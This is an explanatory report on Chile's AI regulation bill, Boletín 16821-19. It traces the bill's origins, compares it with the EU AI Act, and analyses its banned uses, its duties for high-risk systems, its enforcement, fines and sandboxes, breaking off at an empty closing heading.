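# Chile's Artificial Intelligence Bill (Boletín 16821-19)

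## What is the bill, and where did it come from?

Boletín 16821-19 is a bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Chile (a boletín is the Chilean Congress's number for a bill). President Gabriel Boric's government sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 7 May 2024. It would ban some uses of AI, impose duties on others according to the harm they could do, and fine those who break the rules. The Chamber merged it with an older bill by a group of deputies, approved the result and passed it to the Senate, where it still is. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* reports that the Senate's science committee voted unanimously in November 2026 in favour of having a law on the subject. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) reports that the government of Boric's successor, José Antonio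 Kast, filed an amendment on 4 December to replace the whole text.

### Procedure and the European model

A Chilean bill is called a message if the President introduces it and a motion if members of Congress do. It goes first to one chamber, where a committee studies it and reports to the floor. Members first vote "in general" on whether to legislate on the matter, then "in particular" on each article and amendment. If the bill passes both votes, it goes to the other chamber for the same two votes. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must approve the changes, and a joint committee tries to resolve any remaining disagreements. Congress must also ask the Supreme Court for its opinion on bills that affect the powers of the courts. The Chamber wrote to the Court about this bill on 8 May 2024, the day after the bill arrived, and the Poder Judicial (2024) replied on 21 June.

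The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, is usually called "risk-based" because it ties most of its duties to what people use a system for and makes them heavier as the possible harm grows. Its four levels ban uses with an unacceptable risk, allow high-risk uses on conditions, mostly require transparency where the risk is limited, and leave the rest alone. The Chilean government's announcement of its own bill, in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley para regular* (2024), illustrates the idea by contrasting an algorithm meant to influence emotions with one that recommends music. The scheme is easiest to apply when a system has one purpose. The first European draft, of 2021, came before the boom in generative AI, and lawmakers later added separate rules for general-purpose models, with a presumption of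 "systemic risk" for any model whose training takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or more. Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), in *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, a study from Chile's Universidad Católica, conclude that such models make it impossible to classify risk by function. That seems too strong, because a regulator can still classify a hospital's use of a general-purpose model to rank patients. The company that built the model without knowing about the hospital is hard to classify.

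### From a policy to a motion

Chile had a national AI policy before anyone in Congress proposed an AI law. In 2019, the Ministry of Science compared other countries' strategies and found more than 30 AI projects under way or in design in Chilean public services, and President Sebastián Piñera ordered it to write a national policy. A committee of 12 experts helped draft it. The ministry counts more than 8,000 participants, but over 5,300 of them took part in webinars. Detailed comments on the draft came from 209 people and organisations. The resulting policy, *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ministerio de Ciencia, 2021), sets out guidelines for ten years.

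The ministry was cautious about regulation. Objective 3.1.1 of the policy is to build "regulatory certainty" that lets AI develop while respecting fundamental rights. The ministry wanted a flexible framework, an ecosystem free of over-regulation, and rules that fit Chilean conditions and weren't simply copied from other countries. It argued for relying on good-practice guides and private-sector commitments because statutes are rigid, and it promised to look into regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision. The two bills that followed, however, both proposed statutes on a European pattern.

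Boric's government revised the policy in 2023 and 2024, chiefly the part on governance and ethics. Part of the push came from UNESCO, which had issued a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021 and then a method for assessing how ready a country is to apply it. Chile was the first country to go through that assessment, which involved more than 300 participants between June and September 2023. Another 640 took part in an online consultation that followed. The decree approving the new version, the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba actualización de la Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), is dated 11 April 2024, but the official gazette did not publish it until January 2025. The policy's aim had also changed. Amunátegui and colleagues quote the updated version as seeking a "comprehensive regulatory framework" for AI systems. The ministry finished this text 26 days before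 the bill went to Congress, so it probably makes more sense to treat the two as one piece of work than to say that the policy led to the bill.

Eight deputies had filed an earlier motion, 15869-19, on 24 April 2023, and two days later it went to the Chamber's committee on the future, science and technology. Pulso Legislativo FADMED's *Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial, la robótica y las tecnologías conexas* (2023), a legislative file from the Universidad Católica's medical faculty, lists the eight: Eric Aedo (Christian Democrat), Cosme Mellado (Radical), Nelson Venegas (Socialist), Marisela Santibáñez (Communist), Karen Medina and Rubén Darío Oyarzo (both of the populist Partido de la Gente), and the independents Tomás Lagomarsino and Erika Olivera.

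In *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial, la robótica*, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2023) complained that the 2021 policy stood outside the legal order. They also pointed to a constitutional amendment of October 2021 that puts scientific and technological development at the service of people and requires the legislature to protect brain activity in particular. Finally, they cited recent news that a Colombian judge had used ChatGPT in deciding a constitutional claim and that Chile's own prosecutors had announced in March 2023 an AI system to find patterns in criminal records.

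The deputies said they based their motion on the European regulation, which they mistakenly believed the European Parliament had adopted in 2021. It was still a European Commission proposal that year, so they were working from a draft. The motion borrows the draft's categories of unacceptable and high risk, and its definition of AI as software made with any of a list of techniques.

In one respect they went well beyond their model. The motion would have created a National AI Commission under the Ministry of Science, with the minister in the chair and unpaid members. The Chamber's science committee, its Senate counterpart and the council of university rectors would each have recommended two people. Every developer, provider and user of an AI system would have needed this commission's permission before starting to develop, sell, distribute or use it in Chile. The procedure went like this:

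1. The applicant hands over all the technical documentation, and the commission may run its own tests on the system.
2. Within 60 calendar days the commission approves the application, rejects it or raises objections. The applicant has 30 days to answer objections, and the commission another 30 to decide.
3. It refuses any system of unacceptable risk. A high-risk system must first meet a list of requirements, among them a risk-management plan, automatic event logs and a button to switch it off.
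4. An approved system gets a certificate for five years. A substantial modification means a new application.

The European draft had no general licence of this kind, and the Chilean one was worded very broadly. The motion defined a "user" as any person or company that uses an AI system, and its list of techniques included statistical approaches and search and optimisation methods. Read literally, it required a licence for a student using a chatbot or a delivery firm using route-planning software. The motion's sponsors probably didn't intend this, since they warned in the same document against raising the cost of AI products disproportionately. But the article made no exception for low-risk systems, and the fine for breaking the rules would have been 200 UTM (an inflation-indexed unit used for fines in Chilean law), or about 14.6 million pesos at the December 2026 value.

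### The hearings and the message

The committee used the motion as an occasion to hear evidence from about 100 experts over eight months, according to a slide presentation of 31 May 2024, *Proyecto de Ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). Amunátegui and colleagues count more than 35 "actors" who appeared in 2023 and 2024. The count of experts may refer to individuals and the count of actors to organisations, but neither source explains its method.

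Meanwhile, the Senate had set up its own working group of more than 100 specialists in five sub-groups, including philosophers, journalists, sociologists, engineers and database experts. The group was convened by the Senate's committee on future challenges, which had called for a national strategy in 2019 and would vote on the bill in 2026. Amunátegui and colleagues report that the group agreed on the need to put the basic principles of AI into law.

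The Ministry of Science, under Aisén Etcheverry, drew on all of this. A later presentation, *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), credits both congressional committees, the expert council on the policy update, and three ministry-led working groups, one each with parliamentary advisers, the Senate's experts and industry. But nobody links specific articles to specific hearings. Other sources are easier to trace. The definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles Chile had accepted in 2019, and the levels of risk come from the EU. Seven of the bill's eight principles (human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, accountability) match the seven guidelines in the updated national policy, often in the same words. The eighth,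 consumer protection, is new.

Boric's government explained its reasons for the bill in the accompanying message, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República por el que inicia* (2024). It argued that AI is a general-purpose technology that can help almost every sector, but that its speed, autonomy and opacity make it hard to regulate in the usual ways. It said that people who design or sell these systems need to know what the law requires of them, and that everyone else needs protection from uses that manipulate, discriminate or put people under mass surveillance. It judged some of these uses so harmful as to be incompatible with Chilean law. The government also wanted to keep what it regarded as Chile's lead in Latin America, through sandboxes and help for small firms. It said that "regulatory certainty" that allows development and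 respects fundamental rights was indispensable, repeating the 2021 policy almost word for word.

The government also addressed the longstanding concern that statutes are too rigid. It preferred to set broad, simple standards in the law and leave the detail to regulations, which a ministry can change more easily. This may not give firms certainty, because they can't tell from the statute alone whether a product counts as high-risk.

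The justification for the European model is weaker. The government cited an international consensus in favour of regulating AI by risk, but in its own survey of other jurisdictions a few pages earlier, only the EU has a scale of risk. For the United States, the survey lists voluntary company commitments, and for China, separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic content and generative AI. The survey shows that governments had similar concerns, but not that they agreed on how to regulate AI.

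The motion and the government's bill share a source and still differ a good deal:

| | Motion 15869-19 (April 2023) | 2024 text (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as AI | Software made with any technique on a list, from machine learning to statistics and search | Machine-based systems that infer outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, from their inputs |
| Whom it covers | Developers, providers and users in Chile | Providers (who put a system on the market or into service), deployers (who use one in their own activity), importers, distributors and representatives; also providers and deployers abroad, if the output serves in Chile |
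| Who lists the high-risk uses | Congress, in the law: 11 areas, plus anything of equivalent risk | The Ministry of Science, by regulation, on a proposal from a Technical Advisory Council |
| Authority | National AI Commission | Data Protection Agency |
| Before use | A permit for every system | No general permit; high-risk systems must meet the rules, and operators must withdraw or disable those that don't |

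The last row matters most in practice. Under the motion, the state would have examined every system in advance. Under the government's version, companies are responsible for complying, and the authority checks and punishes afterwards. Chile's constitution lets only the President propose new public services or paid public posts, which could be why the deputies housed their commission in an existing ministry and left its members unpaid.

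### The merger

Congress can merge bills on the same subject and process them as one text. The only recorded reason for merging the deputies' motion with the government's bill is that both were before the same committee of the Chamber. The merger happened between 7 May 2024, when the government's bill arrived, and 1 August. Pulso Legislativo FADMED's *Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2024), which is current to that later date, already lists the two as merged. The committee had not yet issued a report on either bill. Four of the eight deputies behind the motion sat on the 13-member committee, and one of them, Aedo, chaired it.

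What survives of the deputies' motion is mostly its number and title. The merged bill carries both bills' numbers, and in November 2026 CNN Chile still used the motion's title, including "robotics and related technologies". *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026) dates the whole initiative to 2023. The motion's licensing scheme and National AI Commission are gone. The government counted 31 permanent articles in its own bill (Amunátegui and colleagues count 32), and the Chamber sent 18 to the Senate, covering scope, principles, risk categories, support for innovation, confidentiality and penalties. Some of the motion's prohibitions, such as those on subliminal manipulation and social scoring, closely resemble provisions in the later text, but the ministry could have taken these from the European law.

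## Which AI uses would the bill ban, and what would it require of the others?

The Chamber text sorts uses of AI into four tiers. Its Article 6, which Amunátegui and colleagues reprint, defines them like this:

- Unacceptable risk: uses that are incompatible with people's fundamental rights. Article 7 lists them, and nobody may distribute, market or put into service a system intended for one.
- High risk: uses of a stand-alone system, or of a safety component in a product, that pose a significant risk to fundamental rights, especially if the system fails or someone misuses it.
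- Limited risk: uses with a minor risk of manipulation, deception or error when people interact with the system.
- No evident risk: everything else.

The 2024 text had the same tiers but described them as groups of systems, while the Chamber text describes them as groups of uses. The last paragraph of Article 6 defines "use" to include developing, testing and validating a system, along with any activity by an "operator" (the bill's collective name for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and representatives). *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*, by the digital-policy project CADE, is therefore only partly right to describe the bill as regulating how people use AI and not the technology itself.

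The detailed bans and duties come from the 2024 text, which the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia drafted. The Chamber shortened that text considerably, so some provisions may not survive word for word.

### Scope and exemptions

Article 3 of the 2024 text adopts the OECD's definition of an AI system, under which a machine infers outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The drafters preferred this definition because it describes what systems do, so it can outlast any particular technique. The definition is very broad, and Amunátegui and colleagues report the complaint that it puts very different systems under one set of rules, regulating some too much and others too little. The bill's tiers are meant to address this.

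Article 2 covers providers who market a system in Chile or put it into service there, even free of charge, and deployers based in Chile. State bodies count as both, on the same terms as companies. Private use doesn't make anyone a deployer. The bill also covers importers, distributors and providers' representatives if they are domiciled in Chile, and foreign providers and deployers if someone uses the system's output in Chile. The Senate's summary, as reported by CNN Chile, describes the scope more narrowly, as national or foreign operators "domiciled in Chile". That may just be loose wording, but if it isn't, the law wouldn't cover a foreign chatbot company with no Chilean office.

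The 2024 text has three exemptions. The law would not cover systems developed and used for national defence, which the Ministry of Defence would list in a confidential resolution. Research, testing and development are exempt until a system reaches the market, as long as the work respects fundamental rights. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt. Free and open-source components are exempt unless a provider sells them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system. Researchers and open-source developers would still be liable for damage. The Chamber's definition of "use" is hard to reconcile with the research exemption because it includes development and testing.

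### The banned uses

Article 6 of the 2024 text bans seven kinds of system:

- Subliminal manipulation: techniques people can't perceive that lead them to harm their own physical or mental health. The exception is authorised therapy to which the patient, or a legal representative, has given specific and informed consent, with a health permit where one is needed.
- Exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, disability, poverty or personality traits, in order to change someone's behaviour substantially or limit their will, where this harms or could harm that person or others. The same ban covers systems that are harmful or that affect people's honour, integrity or free sexual development, particularly those of children. It has no exceptions.
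- Biometric categorisation: sorting people by sensitive personal data, or by inferences about it, so that they suffer detrimental or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment. The therapeutic exception applies here too.
- Generic social scoring: rating people by their social behaviour, socio-economic level or personal characteristics, with the same kind of bad treatment as a result. It has no exceptions.
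- Real-time remote biometric identification on video in places open to the public, such as live face recognition in a street. Public security and criminal prosecution bodies may use it to prevent, investigate, detect or punish crimes, to carry out sentences and to guard against threats to public security.
- Untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build face-recognition databases. It has no exceptions.
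- Inferring people's emotions in criminal justice, border control, workplaces and schools. It has no exceptions.

The Chamber text would ban harmful manipulation, social scoring and real-time biometric identification, according to CNN Chile. CADE reports that the ban on subliminal manipulation also covers techniques that undermine decision-making, and that the text keeps the therapeutic exception.

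Two of these bans are loosely drafted. A court could read the second ban as covering any "harmful" system, which would make most of the other bans redundant. The ban on social scoring requires only that the treatment be detrimental *or* unjustifiably discriminatory. Refusing someone a loan because of their income is detrimental to them, so the ban could cover credit scoring, which presumably nobody intended. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, avoids this by requiring that the detrimental treatment be disproportionate, unjustified or unrelated to the setting the data came from.

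The police exception is the widest. Chilean criminal law has three classes of offence, and the exception covers all but the least serious, so the police could use live face recognition to look for an ordinary thief. Article 5 of the European act allows such use only to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. The Senate's summary describes Chile's exceptions as "very qualified", which does not fit the 2024 wording. Either the Chamber narrowed them or the summary overstates how limited they are.

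### High-risk uses

The 2024 text treats a system as high-risk if it poses a significant risk of harm to health, safety, constitutional rights, the environment or consumers' rights. Whether a risk is significant depends on its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and on whether it can affect one person or many. The Chamber text mentions only fundamental rights. This may make little difference for health and the environment, which the constitution also protects, but the constitution has no comparable general guarantee for consumers.

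That test is too vague for companies to apply, so the drafters wanted the ministry to issue a list. The Technical Advisory Council would have proposed the list's contents and revised them at least every two years, and each company would have checked its own systems against it. The science minister or a delegate would have chaired the council, which would have had 15 other members: eight from government bodies, three academics, two people from industry and two from civil society. The minister would have appointed all seven members from outside government, so the government would have had firm control of the list.

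The Chamber removed the council that would have proposed the list, and neither Amunátegui and colleagues nor CADE say who would propose it instead. According to the Senate's summary, stricter duties apply in education, employment, health and public order.

The 2024 text sets these duties:

| Duty | What it involves | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, Art. 8(a) | Repeated assessment over the system's whole life, with plans for failures | Operator |
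| Data governance, Art. 8(b) | Controls on training data that suit the system's purpose, as far as technically possible | Not named; in practice the provider |
| Documentation, Art. 8(c) | Intelligible technical documents that demonstrate compliance | Whoever markets the system or puts it into service |
| Logs, Art. 8(d) | A built-in ability to record information and security events | Not named; in practice the provider |
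| Transparency, Art. 8(e) | A design that operators and recipients can reasonably understand, with outputs that operators can interpret | Not named; in practice the provider |
| Human oversight, Art. 8(f) | A design that lets trained people supervise the system, including under foreseeable misuse | Provider for the design; deployer for the people |
| Accuracy and security, Art. 8(g) | Adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Not named; in practice the provider |
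| Withdrawal, Art. 9 | Immediately disabling, withdrawing or recalling a system that breaks the rules | Operator, with help from its technology supplier |
| Monitoring, Art. 10 | Collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after sale | Deployer |
| Serious incidents, Art. 13 | Notifying the people affected and taking contingency measures | Operator |

The last column is partly guesswork because Article 8 sets requirements for high-risk systems without naming who must meet them. For example, a shop that resells software counts as an operator, but it can't change how the software keeps logs. The bill lets regulators set lighter standards for small firms.

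The bill allows anyone to report a serious incident to the Data Protection Agency but doesn't require anyone to do so. The agency tells the operator, who must notify the people affected within 72 hours of the provider or deployer learning of the incident. The 2024 definition of a serious incident included malfunctions that could have caused death, serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or other damage. Article 3(16) of the Chamber text covers only uses that actually produce such a result, which excludes near misses. It also adds copyright infringement to the definition.

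The text the Chamber passed on 13 October 2025 still requires a design that allows for human control and monitoring, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Draft law on AI regulation*.

### Limited and no evident risk

For limited-risk systems, providers and deployers must try to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. The information must be clear, intelligible and timely. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are exempt, except those that the public uses to report crimes. The Spanish verb is *procurar* (to endeavour), which is unusually weak wording for a duty backed by a fine. The Chamber added a firmer-sounding duty. According to CADE, systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must label that content or disclose that it has been artificially altered.

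The bill sets no specific duties for systems with no evident risk, but Article 4 of the 2024 text requires every operator to observe the bill's eight general principles. In theory, even the maker of a spam filter would have to review the filter's long-term effects on democracy. The 2024 text sets no fine for ignoring a principle.

### An example: hiring

Suppose a Chilean retailer buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and puts a chatbot on its website to answer their questions. The software vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The retailer would be both if its own engineers had built the software. The 2024 text would still cover a vendor abroad, because the retailer uses the rankings in Chile.

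The retailer should check the bans first. The software must not infer emotions from video interviews, at least if an interview counts as happening in a workplace. It also must not guess candidates' ethnicity or health from their faces and mark them down for it. The ban on social scoring probably doesn't apply, because it covers "generic" scoring, and the bill would have little reason to set stricter duties for AI in employment if it had already banned it. This is less clear than the other bans, though, since the software rates people by personal characteristics and a rejection is certainly detrimental.

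Software that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk. Chile's constitution forbids job discrimination on any ground except ability or suitability, and software trained on a company's past hires can repeat its past discrimination. The European act names recruitment as a high-risk use, and so does Peru's AI law, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Under the 2024 text, the Chilean duties would apply once the ministry listed such software.

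The vendor would then have to check, for example, whether the software ranks women below equally qualified men. It would also have to document the system, build in logs and make the rankings interpretable. The retailer would need someone trained to supervise the software, and would have to monitor its results after buying it. If the software broke the rules, the vendor and the retailer would have to switch it off at once. An applicant who suspected discrimination could report it to the Data Protection Agency, because a violation of fundamental rights counts as an incident.

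The chatbot only needs to make clear that it is a chatbot. If it also scored the applicants' answers and passed the scores to the ranking software, it would be part of the high-risk use, and a notice on the website would no longer be enough.

### How close is it to the European act?

Ius Laboris (2025), a network of employment law firms, describes the bill as adopting the same risk classification as the European act. The tiers are the same, but the EU lists high-risk uses in an annex to its act, while Chile would leave the list to a regulation. The EU act also lists the duties of providers and deployers separately. It requires providers to monitor their products after sale, a duty the bill's 2024 text gives to deployers, and to report serious incidents to the authorities.

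European providers must also complete a conformity assessment before they market a high-risk system, which the Chilean bill does not require. The difference is smaller than it sounds because European providers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses, including hiring.

The largest difference concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *La ley de inteligencia artificial de la UE* (Campusano and Giesen, 2024) lists rules for marketing these models among the main parts of the European act. Developers must document the models, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and secure them against attack.

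Neither the 2024 text nor the outline of the Chamber text in Amunátegui and colleagues has a chapter on such models. The closest category is the "technology provider", who supplies pre-trained models, data or software to a deployer. The provider has to help, where appropriate, when an operator withdraws a faulty high-risk system, but isn't itself an operator. If the retailer's vendor had built the ranking software on a large company's model, the vendor would have to explain how the software works, but the bill would give it no clear right to the information it needs from that company.

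In December 2025, Amunátegui and colleagues noted that the EU was still phasing in its own AI Act and that postponements were under discussion.

### The Universidad Católica study

In a study published two months after the Chamber passed the bill, Amunátegui and Aránguiz, who teach law, and Jara, who teaches mathematics, recommend dropping the risk tiers and their penalties. Kast's government has since come to a similar view of the tiers. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported in October that the government's replacement text would have none.

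Some critics of the bill object to having a single AI law at all. They think a framework law for a general-purpose technology makes as little sense as one for electricity or mathematics. A chatbot raises consumer-law questions in customer service and medical-liability questions in surgery, so they would amend each sector's laws instead, with consumer relations, motor vehicles and medical devices among the priorities. The chatbot example is a weak argument against the bill, since classifying AI by use is meant to separate those two cases. Their concern about overlap is stronger, because banks and hospitals already have regulators, and another authority means higher costs and more disputes over who is in charge. The bill partly addresses this by letting firms include AI risk management in procedures that other laws already require.

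The study also criticises the attempt to classify risks in advance, arguing that nobody can foresee every use and that a firm would have to work through a bureaucracy before it entered the market. The Ministry of Science replied in 2025 that the bill requires no prior authorisation. Etcheverry, the minister in 2024, had made the same point in Semanario Local, saying that companies would classify their own systems instead of going through certification. Firms would still bear the cost of writing the documentation and building the logs before launch. Under self-classification, firms that can't afford the duties may not declare that they use AI, according to a 2024 consultation of experts cited by Amunátegui and colleagues. José Luis Ambrosy, a lawyer quoted by the IBA, is more favourable. He thinks the bill addresses the conflict between innovation and protection because it combines test environments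 and help for small firms with heavier duties for high-risk uses.

The paper also describes the principles as empty. Article 1 of the Chamber text, for example, commits the state to promoting AI infrastructure, but no later article provides a way of doing it. The drafters replied that the ministry and the Data Protection Agency would issue guidance to give the principles content, which is reasonable if they do issue it.

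Lawful training data can still produce a discriminatory system, as the hiring example shows. The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia made a similar point in 2024 when it warned that a system can give biased results without malfunctioning. This weakens the study's argument that the bill needs only a legal audit of the training data, and no "ethical" layer, because Chile already has a data protection law and an anti-discrimination law. The study makes a stronger point when it asks why the bill doesn't ban tampering with training data. The 2024 text covers some of the problem by requiring high-risk systems to be secure, but that puts the burden on the victim of the tampering.

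They also complain that the tiers offer no compensation to people harmed by AI. The 2024 text had two articles on civil claims for damage, but their outline of the later Chamber text mentions none, so the complaint may be fair for that version.

They would replace the tiers with minimum technical standards for building any model, and let the courts decide who is liable when something goes wrong. A company certified to a recognised standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management, would be legally presumed to have taken due care. State bodies would need an audit before using AI to allocate benefits because, they argue, it is harder to hold the state responsible afterwards.

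This would suit a patient injured by a surgical robot, who has a large loss and a clear reason to sue. It would do much less for people with small losses, as the authors concede when they describe digital harms as often spread over many people, hard to price and too small for any one person to take to court. A thousand applicants whom the retailer's software ranked slightly too low would be in that position, and most would never find out.

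## Who would enforce the bill, and with what penalties?

Under the 2024 text, the Ministry of Science writes the detailed rules, the Technical Advisory Council advises the ministry, and the Data Protection Agency investigates and imposes fines. Only the ministry existed when the bill went to Congress. The Agency was still only a proposal in another bill, which became Chile's new data protection law, Law 21.719, later in 2024.

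### The three bodies

The ministry can't impose fines. Its main power is to issue the regulation under Article 30, which must list the high-risk and limited-risk systems, the minimum operators must do to comply, and the emergency measures suited to each kind of high-risk system. The ministry will also get a new technology and AI department to support the council's work, according to an announcement by the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia.

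The council proposes the lists, advises on how operators should comply and suggests guidelines for sandboxes. Its members are unpaid, and those from outside government serve for two years. Nine members make a quorum, a majority of those present decides, and the chair breaks ties. The government has nine seats, including the chair, so its members could form a quorum without anyone else. Article 16 disqualifies people for certain criminal convictions, for losing a public post through misconduct or poor performance, and for dependence on illegal drugs. It has no rule on conflicts of interest, so an industry member could help decide whether their employer's product is high-risk.

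The Agency can demand any information it needs from an operator, question managers, employees and anyone else who knows about a case, rule on complaints and impose fines. Everyone who applies the law must keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. The bill gives the Agency no express power to order a dangerous system off the market. The operator must withdraw it, and a civil court could order an operator to stop causing harm.

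The government chose the Agency because every AI system uses data. That argument is reasonable when the system is hiring software or face recognition. It is weaker when the system controls a power plant, because the danger may have nothing to do with personal data and the Agency would need engineers more than privacy lawyers.

The Chamber of Deputies kept only part of this arrangement. CCS's *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a set of June 2025 slides on the Santiago Chamber of Commerce's website, describes the bill after the science committee had approved it. That version still had an expert council, renamed the Ministerial Advisory Council on AI, with the Agency as inspector and a duty to coordinate with the National Cybersecurity Agency. But according to Amunátegui and colleagues' list of its contents, the text that reached the Senate has penalties but no title on governance. The Agency probably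 remains the enforcer, since somebody has to impose the penalties and the slides mention no other enforcer. The deputies may have thought the council unnecessary because a minister can appoint advisers without a statute.

### From complaint to appeal

Suppose a rejected applicant suspects that the retailer's ranking software marks women down. Under Articles 26 and 27 of the 2024 text, the case would go like this:

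1. The applicant complains to the Agency, which could also have opened a case on its own initiative. The Agency puts an official in charge.
2. The Agency sends the retailer a statement of charges, with the facts and the rules it believes the retailer broke.
3. The retailer has 15 working days to reply and submit evidence.
4. If important facts are still in dispute, the Agency may allow ten days for further evidence. It must admit any relevant evidence the retailer offers, or explain its refusal.
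5. The Agency issues a decision that answers each of the retailer's arguments. If it finds an infringement, it sets the fine in the same decision. The procedure can't last longer than six months.
6. The retailer has 15 working days to challenge the decision in the court of appeals for the place where it is based. The court can suspend the decision to prevent irreparable harm. It asks the Agency for a report and may then uphold, change or cancel the fine.
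7. The losing side has ten working days to go to the Supreme Court, which decides without hearing the lawyers argue.

The applicant could also go to court if the Agency unlawfully dropped or stalled her case and this harmed her. Ten days is very little time to test ranking software on a few thousand CVs, so the Agency would have to use its inspection powers and do most of its testing before it brought charges.

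The Chamber had asked the Supreme Court specifically about the appeal in Article 27. In its opinion of 21 June 2024 (Oficio 199-2024), published by the Poder Judicial, the Court found the procedure broadly in line with a model it had adopted in 2021. It agreed with the 15-day deadline, the power to suspend a decision and the court's power to change a fine. Its objections were mostly technical:

- Claimants should be able to choose between the court where the Agency made its decision and the court where the decision took effect. The bill offers only the court where the claimant is based.
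- The first check on an appeal should also cover whether it arrived on time, and claimants should get a chance to correct formal mistakes.
- The bill should say what kind of appeal goes to the Supreme Court. The Court's own preference is cassation, a review for legal and procedural errors, with no second full hearing.

The Court's broader complaint was that the AI bill would add another procedure for challenging administrative decisions. Chile already has about 100, each with its own rules. The Court would prefer specialised administrative courts or, failing that, one common procedure.

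Congress probably did not act on any of this. Amunátegui and colleagues mention no appeal procedure in their outline of the Chamber text, so the Chamber may have deleted the article the Court wanted to improve. In that case, the rules in Law 21.719 for challenging the Agency's decisions could apply. No evidence links such a deletion to the Court's opinion, and the Chamber cut much else at the same time.

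### The fines

Article 24 of the 2024 text creates three classes of infringement, and Article 25 sets a maximum fine for each. The Chamber text still has penalties, though the amounts may have changed.

| Class | Infringement | Maximum in UTM | In pesos | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Breaking the transparency rules for limited-risk systems | 5,000 | 364,010,000 | about 354,000 |
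| Serious | Breaking the Article 8 rules for high-risk systems | 10,000 | 728,020,000 | about 708,000 |
| Very serious | Putting a banned system into service or using one | 20,000 | 1,456,040,000 | about 1.42 million |

The conversion uses the December 2026 values of 72,802 pesos to the UTM and 1,027.82 pesos to the dollar. The highest fine, 20,000 UTM, equals 1,456,040,000 pesos, which is 100 times the fine in the deputies' motion.

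Chile's maximum fine, about US$1.42 million, is still small next to the EU's. Article 99 of the EU's AI Act allows fines for banned uses of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fixed amount alone is more than 25 times the Chilean maximum. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the EU maximum rises to €700 million, while the Chilean one stays the same. A company that size might well decide that using a banned system in Chile was worth the fine.

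When setting a fine, the Agency must consider how long the infringement lasted, how many people it affected and how badly, the operator's size and annual sales, what the operator did to limit the damage, and whether it cooperated. Small firms should therefore pay less, but the bill does not lower the maximum fine for them or raise it for repeat offenders.

Article 24 also omits the duties to withdraw a faulty high-risk system, to monitor a system after sale and to tell people about a serious incident. If the retailer found out that its software had discriminated against a thousand applicants and told no one, the Agency could fine it for the faulty software but apparently not for failing to notify people. This looks like an oversight, since the duty to notify has a 72-hour deadline.

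### Civil claims and public bodies

Because fines don't compensate people who suffer damage from the use of an AI system, Article 28 of the 2024 text lets them sue the operator. They can ask a court to stop the harmful acts, award damages, order measures to prevent further harm and make the operator pay to publish the judgment in a newspaper. Under Article 29, these claims follow Chile's summary procedure, which is faster than the ordinary one. The Supreme Court supported using the summary procedure.

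The accompanying message describes this as liability for fault, so an applicant would have to show both that the retailer was negligent and that the software harmed her. The text doesn't shift the burden of proof or give her access to the software's logs. A prior finding by the Agency would presumably help her a good deal, but these articles don't specify what weight a civil court should give it. The outline of the Chamber text mentions no civil claims, so people may have to rely on general liability law anyway.

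The bill puts public bodies under the same duties as companies, but it is less clear that the Agency could punish them. The definitions of provider and deployer cover "natural or legal persons" and, separately, state bodies. Article 19, which gives the Agency power to impose fines, mentions only natural or legal persons. A ministry could argue that this omission protects it, while the Agency could reply that Article 25 makes any breach of the law punishable and that its procedure applies to every operator. Even if the Agency won, a fine on a public hospital would come out of the budget for treating patients.

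### Sandboxes and small firms

Any state body may set up a sandbox in its own field. The health ministry, for example, could let a company test diagnostic software for a limited time before the product went on sale. They would agree on a plan, and the ministry would supervise the tests. If the tests revealed a significant risk to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy or the environment, the company would have to reduce it at once. If the company failed to do so, the ministry could suspend or end the tests.

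A company that follows the sandbox plan and the ministry's guidance in good faith doesn't have to pay administrative fines, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. The Agency doesn't have to take part in agreeing the plan, so another public body could in effect limit the Agency's power to fine. The bill doesn't require anyone to create a sandbox, whereas the European act requires each member state to have at least one.

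Article 22 would give small firms priority in sandboxes, if the budget allows, along with training and awareness programmes. It also calls for more participation by small firms in the Technical Advisory Council, but only by asking an existing small-business council for its opinions, and it reserves no seats on the Advisory Council for them. The lighter technical standards that regulators may set for small firms would probably save them more money than any of these measures.

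### When the law would take effect

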